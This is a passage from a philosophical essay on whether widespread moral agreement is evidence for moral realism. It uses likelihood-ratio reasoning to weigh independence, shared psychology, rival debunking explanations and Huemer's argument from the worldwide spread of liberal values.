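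Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, as there are in arithmetic but mostly not in morality. Suppose people are right 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of a hundred wrong answers at random. If two of them independently agree, and all the answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are 225 to 1. On a yes-or-no question the odds are only 2.25 to 1, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. This probably helps to explain another of Kelly's examples, a television quiz with multiple-choice questions. The studio audience's favourite answer was right 91% of the time, while an expert friend on the telephone was right about 65% of the time. Audience members who didn't know the answer could spread their guesses over several wrong ones.

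Most of the moral agreement in the surveys is on yes-or-no questions. Respondents in all 42 countries ranked the three trolley cases in the same order. This is a little more informative, since three cases can be ranked in six ways, but a shared psychology would still produce the same order everywhere.

Few people copy their moral beliefs as mechanically as a cheating student copies answers, and philosophers disagree about how milder kinds of deference affect the evidence. In a 2001 paper on how to choose between experts, Alvin Goldman described a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He argued that someone who knows this, and has already taken the guru's opinion into account, should give the followers' opinions no further weight. More generally, opinions that are completely dependent on one another count as a single opinion.

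Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that deference comes in different forms. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks Beth's reasoning, or considers whether she is good at logic, his agreement is some additional evidence that she is right. Lackey calls this kind of deference autonomous dependence. If he copies her blindly, his agreement is worthless as evidence, but Lackey attributes this to the irrational way he formed his belief and sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

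The likelihood ratio helps settle this. Suppose Chad, after checking, would endorse a correct answer 80% of the time and an incorrect one 50% of the time. His endorsement then multiplies the ratio by 1.6. An endorsement from a follower who endorses everything leaves it unchanged. So Goldman is right about the guru's followers, and Lackey is right about people who would have been less likely to go along with a false belief. Most adults are presumably somewhere in between.

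*When Experts Disagree* (Coady 2006) also rejects Goldman's principle. Coady argues that its formal defence rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of "going by the numbers". But he thinks the principle points towards an important truth, which he explains using economists' work on *information cascades*. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose.

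Suppose that ten judges with *p* = 0.6 vote in turn, and the first two both follow their own impressions and say yes. A third judge whose own impression is no should still say yes, because two impressions outweigh one, and so should every judge after that. All ten say yes, but only the first two have contributed a judgement of their own, so the ratio is 2.25 rather than the 58 that ten independent judgements would give. The group's agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, even though the others had good reason to defer.

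Moral education has some of the same features. Children learn from their parents to share and not to lie, long before they can assess either rule, and each generation has good reason to trust the previous one. Kelly regards this kind of dependence as the best objection to the argument about God, but he gives defenders a partial reply. People can later give up a belief they acquired from others, so we need to explain why they keep it. Nearly everyone learns from a teacher that 2 + 2 = 4, but the teaching doesn't explain why it keeps seeming true for the rest of their lives.

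This reply is weaker for morality. Someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will soon run into trouble counting money, but a false moral belief need not cause its holder any trouble. As Braddock concedes, strong majorities have believed that slavery was permissible, and that belief lasted for a very long time. The slaves were in the best position to see the mistake, but they had little influence on accepted opinion. A rule's persistence is better evidence for it when the people it burdens are free to complain. Parental duty does fairly well by this standard, since parents carry most of the burden and are among those who endorse it.

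### People who think alike

People's judgements can fail to be independent even when nobody defers to anyone else. Barnett describes a woman, Dawn, who can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people who can tell from its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions are perfectly rational, and none of them defers to anyone. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all rely on the same method, which is no more reliable than Dawn's.

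Barnett concludes that the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether one could have predicted it. If we can predict a second person's opinion with certainty from the first's, the second opinion adds no evidence. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with a similar point. If two people are bound to respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is only one piece of evidence, even if they have never had any contact.

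For moral agreement, shared psychology is a more serious problem than deference. Defenders of common-consent arguments like to cite isolated peoples who arrived at the same belief, as Kelly recommends. Isolation rules out copying but not a shared psychology. If people everywhere are appalled by the neglect of a child because of their shared psychology, we can predict the next society's reaction from those of the societies we know, so including it adds very little evidence.

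People can agree predictably and still be right. We can predict that the next person will say that 2 + 2 = 4, and that doesn't make us doubt the answer. But we have other reasons to trust the way people add, and we need a similar reason to trust the way they make moral judgements.

Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, tries to give a very general reason to trust other people. No one can show that their own faculties are reliable as a whole, because any test would have to use those faculties, but people have to rely on them to live a normal life. By using them, a person discovers that others have the same faculties, and she has no reason to assume that hers are generally better. If she is consistent, she must assume that other people are also generally reliable. She could still rely only on herself, but then she would be ignoring a good means of finding the truth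 merely because it belongs to someone else. Zagzebski thinks such a person cares more about her own faculties than about the truth.

The argument extends fairly easily to morality. Zagzebski includes many emotions among the faculties we have to trust, and moral judgements often involve indignation or admiration. The argument also doesn't need to explain how moral facts could produce moral beliefs. That may be an advantage over Kelly's approach, which treats agreement as something to be explained. In *Is the fact that other people believe in God a reason*, Dobrzeniecki compares the two approaches as defences of belief in God and finds Zagzebski's more promising.

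However, Zagzebski trusts other people because they have the same faculties as she does, and this is also why their agreement adds so little. At most, she shows that a stranger's moral reaction deserves the same initial trust as one's own, not that a billion similar reactions deserve much more trust than one. The trust is also provisional, since she allows that further use of our faculties can show that some of them are unreliable, and she does not trust jealousy at all.

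Widespread agreement can still help us identify one person's errors. A person's moral judgement may reflect a bad mood, a strange upbringing or a private interest, and if almost everyone else disagrees with it, one of these is probably the reason. But as with Grotius's witnesses, agreement doesn't help us find errors that everyone shares.

Braddock seems to overlook that a natural disposition is itself a common source of belief when he defends the argument about God. He replies to the independence objection that people do not simply take their belief in God from a few original sources. Psychological research suggests that people are naturally disposed to believe in powerful, knowing creators, and he infers that the belief is "suitably independent". This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that religion spread only by word of mouth, but it does not make the belief independent of the shared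 disposition. A defender of parental duty who appealed to natural parental feeling would face the same problem.

### What people would believe anyway

The remaining way to defend the argument is to show that people would be much less likely to agree if the claim were false. In Kelly's version of this point, we can infer that a popular belief is true only if its truth is part of the best explanation of its popularity. He adds that a plausible rival explanation can weaken the inference considerably, even without independent evidence for the rival.

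Meierding (1998), in *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, gives a numerical version. His evidence is that a majority of people believe in an all-powerful and all-knowing being. He suggests that the probability of a majority believing this is 0.3 if such a being exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises even odds to 75% confidence. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't assume believers are independent. It treats the whole pattern of belief as one piece of evidence, so the two probabilities should already include the effects of any copying or shared instinct.

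But we have to estimate those probabilities, and Meierding's reasons for his estimates don't carry over well to morality. He thinks belief in God is more likely if God exists because God would be an additional cause of it. God could answer prayers, for instance, or implant the belief directly. A parental duty can't do anything like that, so a moral realist needs another account of how the truth makes the belief more likely.

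The other estimate is the probability that people would hold the belief if it were false. Meierding considers the objection that religion is useful to societies and so would be widespread even if it were false. One of his replies is that this is circular, because scholars devised such theories to explain religious beliefs they already knew about, while the estimate has to set that knowledge aside. Even if this reply works for religion, it fails for the best-attested moral beliefs. One could predict without a survey that people who depend on each other will approve of helping relatives and repaying favours, whether or not these are duties. Curry and colleagues did predict this from their theory of cooperation.

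So a figure like 0.1 is much too low. If we instead give widespread approval of helping relatives a probability of 0.9 if there is a duty to help them and 0.8 if there isn't, the approval raises someone's confidence in the duty from 50% to about 53%. These numbers are guesses too, but an honest guess probably wouldn't put them very far apart.

Braddock's second argument avoids this problem for religion by stressing how easily cultures could have developed differently. If there were no God, he argues, it would be surprising for about 90% of people to end up believing in one. The equivalent for morality would be agreement on a rule that societies could easily have done without. That would be better evidence than agreement about helping one's family, but we would also expect less agreement on such rules, as with rules about sex and food. Paul Bloom suggests that people everywhere care what happens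 to a loved one's corpse. This might be an exception, since the concern is less obviously useful. Even then, an attachment to the living person that outlasts their death would explain it fairly well.

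## Whether moral facts are the best explanation of moral agreement

The calculations about judges and juries assumed that there is a moral truth for people to find. The general common-consent argument is meant to work without that assumption. It infers that there are moral truths people can recognise, because these would best explain why people agree. If the argument succeeds, even someone with no opinion on whether moral truths exist has a reason to believe in them.

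Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*. A doctor uses it when she concludes from a child's fever and particular rash that the child has measles. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, gives two standards for comparing explanations. First, a better explanation fits with what we know independently and accounts for more kinds of things. Second, it assumes less while explaining at least as much.

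A good explanation assumes as little as possible, and moral facts are an extra assumption. Realists and anti-realists already agree that people have emotions, interests, parents and neighbours, all of which affect what they believe. A realist therefore has to find something that these can't explain as well as moral facts can. Gilbert Harman's well-known argument against realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that nothing meets this condition, because the best explanation of what we observe never needs moral facts. If the general common-consent argument worked, widespread agreement would be a counterexample to Harman's claim.

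### The comparison with science

Physicists often disagree about a hypothesis for years and then come to agree. The usual explanation is that there was a fact to discover and their experiments eventually led them to it. Realists such as Michael Smith and Michael Huemer think moral agreement has the same kind of cause.

The comparison works best when the people who agree have little else in common. Sneddon (2009) sets out an argument against moral realism which holds that scientists from quite different cultures can typically agree in assessing an explanation, that this is one hallmark of scientific success, and that ethics lacks it. The last claim goes too far if it covers all of ethics, since the survey of 60 societies found none that on the whole disapproved of helping relatives or repaying debts. But while we know roughly how scientists from different cultures reach agreement, by examining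 the same evidence, we mostly don't know how the 60 societies reached theirs.

A more basic difference is that agreement in science usually helps to pick out the right answer to a question that we already assume has one, as agreement does in the argument about parental duty. It rarely has to show that a whole subject contains facts. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, quotes David Brink's remark that nobody took astronomers' deep disagreement about black holes to show that there was no fact about whether black holes exist. People believed that there was such a fact before the astronomers agreed, and the later agreement was evidence about what the fact was.

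People can make this assumption about physics because physical facts seem to explain many things besides physicists' opinions, as Thomas Pölzler points out in an exchange that Singh discusses. If physicists were badly wrong about electricity, radios wouldn't work. It is harder to name something that would fail if a society were badly wrong about revenge. Some realists would answer that injustice also has effects, because people who suffer it rebel. But an anti-realist can explain the rebellion by the suffering and anger, without deciding whether the treatment was unjust.

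### Wiggins's principle and favourable circumstances

A realist who explains moral agreement by moral facts needs some connection between those facts and what people believe. Without one, moral facts could exist and make no difference to anyone's opinions. Wiggins's principle that people will converge on a truth under favourable circumstances supplies such a connection. Russ Shafer-Landau described a realism with inaccessible facts as "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal", and most realists agree at least that people can know some moral truths when conditions are good.

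The principle leaves open how often people would converge on false claims. It also applies only to favourable circumstances, and most moral agreement did not arise in such circumstances, since people usually acquire their moral views as children.

Moral philosophers perhaps come closest to favourable circumstances, since they have the training and the time, but they don't agree about theory. Singh cites a survey of 1,972 professional philosophers in which 26% favoured deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results), 24% consequentialism (the view that only results matter), 18% virtue ethics (which starts from good character) and 32% something else. They seem to agree more about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent studies that found clear majorities on several supposedly contested questions in applied ethics. Derek Parfit thought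 it too early to draw conclusions from philosophers' disagreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time. That gives realists a reason to be patient, but it also means they are mostly still hoping for the most relevant agreement.

### Smith and Brink on moral argument

Smith thinks that the history of moral argument already gives grounds for this hope. He makes three observations in reply to people who think that moral disagreement refutes realism:

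1. Alongside entrenched disagreements there are areas of entrenched agreement.
2. In the past, people resolved similarly entrenched disagreements, partly through moral argument.
3. Where a present disagreement looks intractable, we can often explain it in ways that don't suggest that fully rational people would disagree. The parties may be reasoning badly, for example, or may not know the relevant non-moral facts.

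Since moral argument tends to produce agreement, Smith also thinks we have reason to expect that fully rational people would converge in what they want. He thinks the best explanation of this tendency toward agreement is that people are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths they can discover by reflection, without observation. These truths don't depend on what anyone actually wants, but Smith connects them with what fully rational people would want.

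The strength of the tendency is hard to estimate from a list of disputes that have ended, since a dispute like the one over slavery is on the list only because it was settled. We would also need to count the disputes that continue after centuries of argument, including the ones between moral theories. Smith can attribute many of those to bias or ignorance, but the more powerful bias and ignorance are, the less reason a realist had to expect agreement in the first place.

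Brink adds that where attitudes to practices people once accepted and now condemn have undergone "informed and reflective change", they have almost always gone from approval to disapproval. He regards this as defeasible evidence of moral progress. Peter Singer made a similar point about impartiality. People once thought they should be impartial only within their own group, and moral thought has slowly moved towards including everyone. Singer asked whether this was an accident of history or the direction in which reason leads.

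Part of Brink's pattern is trivial, because a society that approves of slavery and then changes its mind can only come to disapprove of it. The pattern is interesting only if many people who already disapproved also thought hard about the practice and did not come to approve of it. This is probably true of slavery, since people in societies that condemn it have discussed its wrongness for generations and hardly any have ended up in favour. But we could easily call the changes we like "informed and reflective" and attribute the others to prejudice, and then the pattern would follow from our own moral views.

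### Williams's objection

Bernard Williams accepted that human beings might well converge in their ethical outlook, but he thought that even complete convergence would not support moral realism. In his view, we can hope for a convergence in science whose best explanation "involves the idea that the answer represents how things are", but there is no coherent hope of this in ethics. If people did converge in ethics, it would be a mistake to think they had been guided by how things are.

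Hassan points out that this is so far a thesis, not an argument. He finds a reason for it in Mackie's contrast between scientific and moral disagreement. On Hassan's reading, two biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle the matter. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to sympathy, but have no comparable agreement about how much any of these proves.

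The contrast is real, but physics may be the wrong comparison if moral truths are a priori, as Smith believes. Numbers don't act on mathematicians the way light acts on a telescope, yet few people doubt that mathematicians agree on a theorem partly because it is true. So a realist doesn't have to show that moral facts cause moral beliefs in any ordinary way. But mathematics is an imperfect comparison too, because mathematicians have proofs that anyone with enough training can check line by line. When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, they can normally find the line they disagree on. Moral arguments sometimes come close to this, for instance when someone shows that an opponent treats two similar cases differently. But the opponent can often deny that the cases are similar, and there is no agreed way to check whether they are.

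Williams seems right that convergence alone doesn't show whether the truth guided it. He had weaker grounds for ruling out in advance that truth ever guides convergence. Whether truth played any part in a particular convergence depends at least partly on the history of how people changed their minds.

### Rhetoric, fear and coercion

Hassan says that moral argument has led people to the truth only if at least one side encountered a sound argument, recognised it as sound and changed its view for that reason. He describes several other ways people come to agree, which he calls *arational* because they don't depend on reasoning about what is true.

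Some of them operate within argument itself. A good speaker can win people over with a bad case. So, apparently, can an attractive one: Hassan cites a study in which young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. (Accepting an offer is not the same as thinking it fair, so this is weak evidence about moral beliefs.)

People may also agree because they are afraid to stand out. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, participants in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgements converged when they had to describe what they saw to the group. The movement was an illusion, so their judgements did not converge on a real distance. Hassan thinks they were probably afraid of looking stupid. They may also just have been unsure and treated the other reports as evidence, which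 would have been sensible. Either way, their agreement would have misled an outsider who took it as evidence of how far the light had moved.

Another problem is that the two sides of a moral argument have often been very unequal. David Sobel observes that people have often addressed moral arguments "to those poorly positioned to object". Hassan's main examples are colonial societies. When a state occupies a people's land, they can become a minority whose testimony the majority ignores out of prejudice, and they gradually lose the institutions that kept their own moral views alive. Their descendants may agree with the majority, perhaps even after a debate, but one that the minority never had a fair chance of winning.

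People can also come to agree on moral questions without any argument. Trade and advertising have led more and more people to wear the same brands of trainers and use the same phones, and they could spread moral attitudes in much the same way, without anyone discovering a moral truth. Richard Joyce suggests that people might also settle on a common rule because they want to have one and don't much mind which.

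Rulers can also put pressure on dissenters. From the seventh century, Islamic states gave non-Muslims legal protection in return for a special tax, the jizya, which gave them a financial reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Hassan supposes that later generations came to hold it sincerely. In the tenth century, adopting Christianity helped the Danes stay independent of the Germans, and the wealth of the Christians they met gave the Danish nobility another motive to convert.

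These causes explain convergence much better than they explain agreement that was there all along. Conquest can make a subject people adopt its rulers' religion, but both peoples probably approved of helping relatives before the conquest. For such long-standing agreement, Hassan quotes more suitable rival explanations from Simon Fitzpatrick, who suggests that it may come from "joint cultural inheritance" or innate constraints on what moral rules people can accept. Smith's two observations therefore have different rival explanations, and evidence that conquest spread a moral code would not explain the first.

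A realist can also reply that a collection of local causes doesn't explain a broad pattern. If fear changed minds in one country, a tax in another and a good speaker in a third, it would be a coincidence that all three ended up with the same view. Shaun Nichols, himself an anti-realist about this, accepts that critics of the realist explanation need an alternative that covers the whole trend.

Hassan answers that a *genealogy* can do this. A genealogy of morals is a history of how people's moral attitudes developed from something else. In Nietzsche's version, oppressed people who couldn't take revenge on their masters came to resent them, and out of this resentment they unconsciously produced a morality of equality and compassion that protected the weak. Any society with a similar hierarchy would contain similar resentments, so the new values could spread widely and extend to more and more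 groups. Hassan uses this account to show that a single cause could explain a broad pattern without any moral facts, not to claim that it actually happened.

### Whether a possible cause is enough

Hassan concludes that the "mere possibility" of such explanations is enough to undermine arguments like Smith's. He agrees with Joyce that Smith weakened his own case by saying that people resolved past disputes only *inter alia* ("among other things") through moral argument.

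It seems too strong to say that the mere possibility of another explanation defeats the realist one, since another explanation is always possible, even in science. Physicists could all believe in electrons because they fear for their careers. Hassan considers this kind of case and replies that science has an accepted method for settling disputes, and that fear of dissent is unlikely to take hold in a discipline that rewards new discoveries. That is a sensible reply, though he may underestimate how much scientists worry about their reputations. But it concerns how likely it is that fear produced the agreement. If the mere possibility were enough, he would have to give up the realist explanation of agreement in physics too.

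The strength of a rival explanation depends on how probable its cause is and how much agreement that cause would produce. A cause with only a 1% chance of having operated can raise the probability that people would agree if there were no moral facts by at most one percentage point, even if it would have guaranteed agreement. Several unlikely causes can add up, but only if each could have produced the agreement we actually find, and a persuasive speaker could not have persuaded 60 societies.

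On the other hand, a realist can't just wait for someone to prove that a rival cause operated. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) quotes Huemer as saying that it is reasonable to endorse moral realism "unless and until a better account appears". That would be fair if the realist explanation were detailed and its rivals were vague, but they are all rather vague. Nichols complained that there are too many good explanations of where our moral norms came from and not enough historical evidence to choose between them. In that situation, it would be odd to believe any one of them outright.

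Hassan also makes a more modest claim, which is harder to dispute. Realists who rely on the history of moral argument have to show that argument caused the convergence and that people responded to the quality of the arguments. Sobel likewise writes that Smith's case "will have to be genuinely historical", and that it must persuade us that the convergence was due mostly to facts, logic and reason, and less to force and guile. Smith's *inter alia* does little to weaken his case, since he has to show only that good arguments contributed substantially, not that they were the sole cause.

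One way to look for this contribution is to ask who changed their minds and whether doing so went against their interests. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, uses self-interest to explain moral disagreement. He says it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had found it unobjectionable, or if the rich believed in socialism and the poor in libertarianism. We can apply the same reasoning to agreement. If slave owners come to condemn slavery while it is still making them rich, self-interest does not explain the change, and fear is a poor explanation if their neighbours still approve. If they condemn it only after losing a war, we learn very little about the quality of the arguments against it.

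Enoch's most striking example is a view that nearly everyone rejects. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away almost everything they own to relieve famine, and that failing to do so is almost as bad as murder. Enoch isn't sure that they are right, but he says that even if they are, the general rejection of their view is easy to explain. Accepting it would mean either giving up most of one's belongings or thinking of oneself as a terrible person. Almost everyone would therefore reject the view whether or not it was true, so their rejection is very poor evidence that it is false.

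Enoch admits that his explanations are "mere sketches" that need further philosophical and empirical work. He adds that his opponents' explanation is equally incomplete. Both sides' explanations of agreement are also incomplete.

### Which way agreement counts

Realists and anti-realists also disagree about whether moral agreement could support realism at all. Huemer argues that if disagreement counts against realism, agreement must be able to support it. Hassan denies this symmetry, arguing that arational causes can produce agreement whether or not there are moral facts.

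In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) agrees with Huemer that moral agreement is evidence about moral realism, but thinks it counts against realism rather than for it. He argues that if there were moral facts independent of our minds, we would expect a lot of moral disagreement. Since we don't find much, he concludes that moral realism is false. He expects disagreement because finding the truth about an objective subject often takes "painstaking inquiry and methodical reasoning" (quoted in Singh), frequently by professionals. Most people have never done any professional moral inquiry, so if they agree, their agreement probably doesn't come from such inquiry.

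Sauer's argument depends on moral truths being hard to find. Some truths, like those of quantum mechanics, are hard, and people without training get them wrong. Others are easy, such as the fact that unsupported stones fall. Everyone agrees about that, and their agreement doesn't suggest that there is no fact about stones. A realist can say that the duty to care for one's children is easy in the same way. But the argument is a problem for Smith, who describes the truths on which people are converging as "extremely unobvious", because it would be surprising if most people had found truths like that.

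Another reply is that realism by itself predicts neither agreement nor disagreement. Realism is a claim about what moral truths there are, not about whether anyone's opinions reflect them, as Enoch notes about his own version. Predicting either requires a further assumption about how easily people can discover moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about arguments from disagreement, which need something like Wiggins's principle to count against realism.

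If moral facts are completely hidden from us, people will agree exactly as often as they would if there were no moral facts, so neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence about whether such hidden facts exist. Agreement might, however, support the combined view that there are moral facts and that people can recognise some of them. Huemer and Sauer both think that realists hold such a view, but they disagree about how easily people can recognise moral facts.

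### Working it out with probabilities

Probability theory doesn't tell us whether Huemer or Sauer is right, but it does rule out some combinations of views. Suppose we divide the possible findings into just two, agreement and disagreement on some range of moral questions. Suppose also that agreement has a probability of 0.6 if realism (with some access to the facts) is true and 0.5 if anti-realism is true. The likelihood ratio for agreement is then

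$$\frac{0.6}{0.5} = 1.2$$

Disagreement has a probability of 0.4 on realism and 0.5 on anti-realism, because in each case the two probabilities must add up to 1. Its ratio is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

Someone who starts out 50% confident in moral realism should become about 55% confident on finding agreement and about 44% confident on finding disagreement. If agreement is more probable given realism than given anti-realism, disagreement must be less probable given realism than given anti-realism. Agreement and disagreement therefore can't both support realism or both count against it.

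Huemer is right that a philosopher who thinks disagreement about a set of moral questions is evidence against realism has to accept that agreement about them would have been evidence for it. But Hassan has a point, because the two pieces of evidence can differ greatly in strength. The table gives some examples.

| Assumption | Probability of agreement on realism | Probability of agreement on anti-realism | Ratio for agreement | Ratio for disagreement |
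|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A rival explanation raises only the anti-realist figure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| An arational cause has a 20% chance of forcing agreement, whether or not realism is true | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.8 |
| The same cause has a 90% chance | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.8 |
| Agreement is rare either way | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Realism is true but most moral truths are hard to find | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

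If a rival explanation raises the probability of agreement given anti-realism from 0.5 to 0.6, both ratios become 1, so agreement no longer supports realism and disagreement no longer counts against it. An anti-realist who uses a debunking explanation to cancel the evidence from agreement also loses the evidence from disagreement.

But this requires the rival explanation to make agreement more likely without moral facts and no more likely with them. Rhetoric and coercion make agreement more likely in both cases, since rulers can tax dissenters just as easily whether or not there are moral facts. Suppose an arational cause has a 20% chance of operating and always produces agreement when it does. Out of 100 possible histories with moral facts, people agree in the 20 where the cause operates and in 60% of the other 80, which makes 68. Out of 100 without moral facts, they agree in 20 and in half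 of the other 80, which makes 60. The likelihood ratio for agreement falls from 1.2 to 1.13, so agreement still supports realism slightly.

The ratio for disagreement stays at 0.8, because people disagree only in histories where the cause didn't operate, and the original figures apply there. As the cause becomes more probable, agreement becomes almost worthless as evidence, but disagreement doesn't lose any of its force. So Hassan can consistently say that convergence provides almost no support for realism and that divergence would count against it. But he can say that convergence provides no support only if he also thinks that people would be no more likely to agree if there were moral facts they could recognise.

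A rival explanation brings both ratios to 1 only if it leads people to agree in the same histories as moral insight would. If people need a certain rule in order to live together, for example, that need might lead them to the rule in just those histories where moral insight would have. The insight would then make no further difference to how often they agree. Realists should worry most about this kind of rival, which has to be more specific than rhetoric or fear.

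Agreement can also be much stronger evidence than disagreement. Enoch suggests that because people reason so badly, we should expect disagreement on almost any subject, and that agreement is the surprise that needs explaining. If agreement has a probability of only 0.1 on realism and 0.05 on anti-realism, finding it doubles the odds of realism, while failing to find it lowers them by only about 5%. But it is hard to believe that agreement about helping relatives would be so unlikely without moral facts, since one could easily predict it from people's need for each other.

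Smith's third observation also weakens the support his other two give realism. Suppose bias and ignorance are so common that a realist should expect disagreement half the time. The probability of agreement if realism is true then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as if anti-realism is true. Smith would have shown that disagreement is no problem for realism, but his other two observations would no longer support it.

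The last row of the table represents Sauer's position. Suppose that, if realism is true, the probability of agreement is 0.9 if moral truths are easy to find and 0.3 if they are hard to find. Someone who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely will give agreement a probability of 0.6 on realism, as in the starting figures. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that moral truths are hard to find will give it only 0.45, so for them agreement counts against realism and disagreement counts for it. The dispute between Huemer and Sauer therefore depends on how hard moral truths would be to find if there were any, and people who don't yet know what the truths are will have trouble estimating that.

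Singh points out that Sauer's reasoning can support realism, because moral philosophers have disagreed for centuries despite careful inquiry, and Sauer's premise implies that we should expect disagreement about objective subjects. Brian Leiter uses the same disagreement among philosophers as an argument against realism. Singh is right that it can't be evidence both for and against realism, but it doesn't follow that it is most likely evidence for neither, as he concludes. If one detective thinks a footprint incriminates the butler and another thinks it clears him, at least one of them is mistaken, but the footprint may still be good evidence, and their disagreement is a reason to examine it more carefully.

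The probability rule also applies only when the two findings are about the same questions and together cover all the possibilities. A realist can consistently say that ordinary people's agreement about parental duty and philosophers' disagreement about consequentialism both support realism, because the two findings are about different questions. She could argue that any subject with facts in it has easy and hard questions, and that we should expect agreement only on the easy ones.

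The amount of agreement also matters. Suppose that near-total agreement, near-total disagreement and a mixture of the two have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 if realism is true, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 if anti-realism is true. A mixture then favours realism by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and either extreme counts against it.

The surveys found, roughly, a mixture of agreement and disagreement. But it is not obvious that an anti-realist should consider this result less probable than a realist does. People everywhere share many needs and emotions but live in very different conditions, so even if there were no moral facts, we would expect them to agree on some broad values and disagree about how to apply them. To show that the agreement favors realism, a realist would have to identify particular questions on which people agree even though their shared needs and emotions would not have led them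 to the same answer.

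## Whether the worldwide spread of liberal values supports moral realism

Shared needs and emotions may explain why people approve of helping their relatives, but they less obviously explain why a society would free its slaves or give women the vote. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer uses such changes to argue for moral realism. He claims that societies worldwide have grown more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct and people have slowly come to recognise this.

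Huemer uses "liberal" broadly, for an outlook that recognises people as moral equals, promotes respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal by this definition. He thinks the three parts belong together, unlike those of "schliberalism", an invented view that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is permissible. This matters because liberalism has to be a plausible candidate for the moral truth before anyone looks at the history. If any of a hundred outlooks might be true, realism gives us little reason to expect a trend towards this one.

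The argument does not support parental duty. Huemer even lists the belief that one's own offspring matter more than other people as one that looks like a product of evolutionary bias. For him, a belief that people have always held everywhere can be more suspect than a recent one that goes against their instincts. So the argument from convergence and the argument from agreement can lead to opposite conclusions.

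### The evidence for a trend

Huemer cites changes on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. By the estimates he uses, other people caused between 10% and 30% of all deaths in small-scale societies. Europe's yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages. They also tortured suspected witches until they named others, but most of the world has abolished torture over the past four hundred years. Every country has now outlawed slavery, most within the past two centuries.

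In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when Huemer wrote. Women began to win the vote in large numbers around 1920. The British and French empires broke up during the twentieth century, and Huemer thinks the British gave theirs up more from conscience than from weakness. He suggests that Genghis Khan would have executed someone like Gandhi. He struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values.

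Some of this evidence shows what people do rather than what they value, since fewer murders might mean better policing. Huemer also cites evidence of changed attitudes, such as respectable nineteenth-century writers who praised war for strengthening and purifying people. Hopster, who rejects the argument, points out that the same period includes two world wars and several genocides. He thinks selective examples and a Western point of view make the trend look stronger than it is. But he accepts that a general shift has occurred and that anti-realists should explain it.

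### How reformers could move a society towards the truth

Huemer has to explain how moral truth could affect what whole societies believe. He assumes that people have a general capacity to discover truths by reflection, as in mathematics, and that it sometimes works for ethics. Emotion, self-interest and upbringing interfere with it, more in some people than in others. Hardly anyone can accept a view very far from the norms of their own society, but some people can get slightly closer to the truth than their neighbours.

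Huemer thinks moral reformers tend to win because they are less biased, and so argue better, and because they are more often writers, professors and leaders than their opponents are. Their small improvements add up over several centuries. John Locke, for example, argued that it was wrong to persecute people for their religion, yet refused to tolerate atheists because he thought they could not be trusted to keep an oath. Once people had accepted toleration for all believers, a later generation could extend it to atheists.

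He doesn't claim that injustice physically caused anyone to abolish slavery. His explanation is that the injustice made abolition predictable:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

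Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. An anti-realist can accept both the fourth step and the claim that people came to regard slavery as unjust. Huemer supports the first step with his account of reformers, but the evidence he gives is hard to reconcile with that account. He quotes Aristotle, whom many consider the greatest philosopher, describing the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting. If intelligence and influence go with moral insight, it is surprising that intelligent and influential people so often supported slavery.

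### The charge of coincidence

Huemer thinks anti-realists can't explain the trend without accepting a large coincidence. Genetic change is far too slow to explain it. For example, American racists did not start having fewer children than other people in the 1960s, when segregation laws ended. Culture can change fast enough, but saying that we oppose slavery because our culture does doesn't explain why our culture changed. He adds that the changes don't look random, because they fit a single coherent outlook, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

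If each change had a separate explanation, it would be a coincidence that they all happened in the same period. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, and slavery may have declined because it suits farming better than industry. But women's suffrage also gained support in that period, while people came to see war as less glamorous and torture as less acceptable, and each of these changes would need its own explanation.

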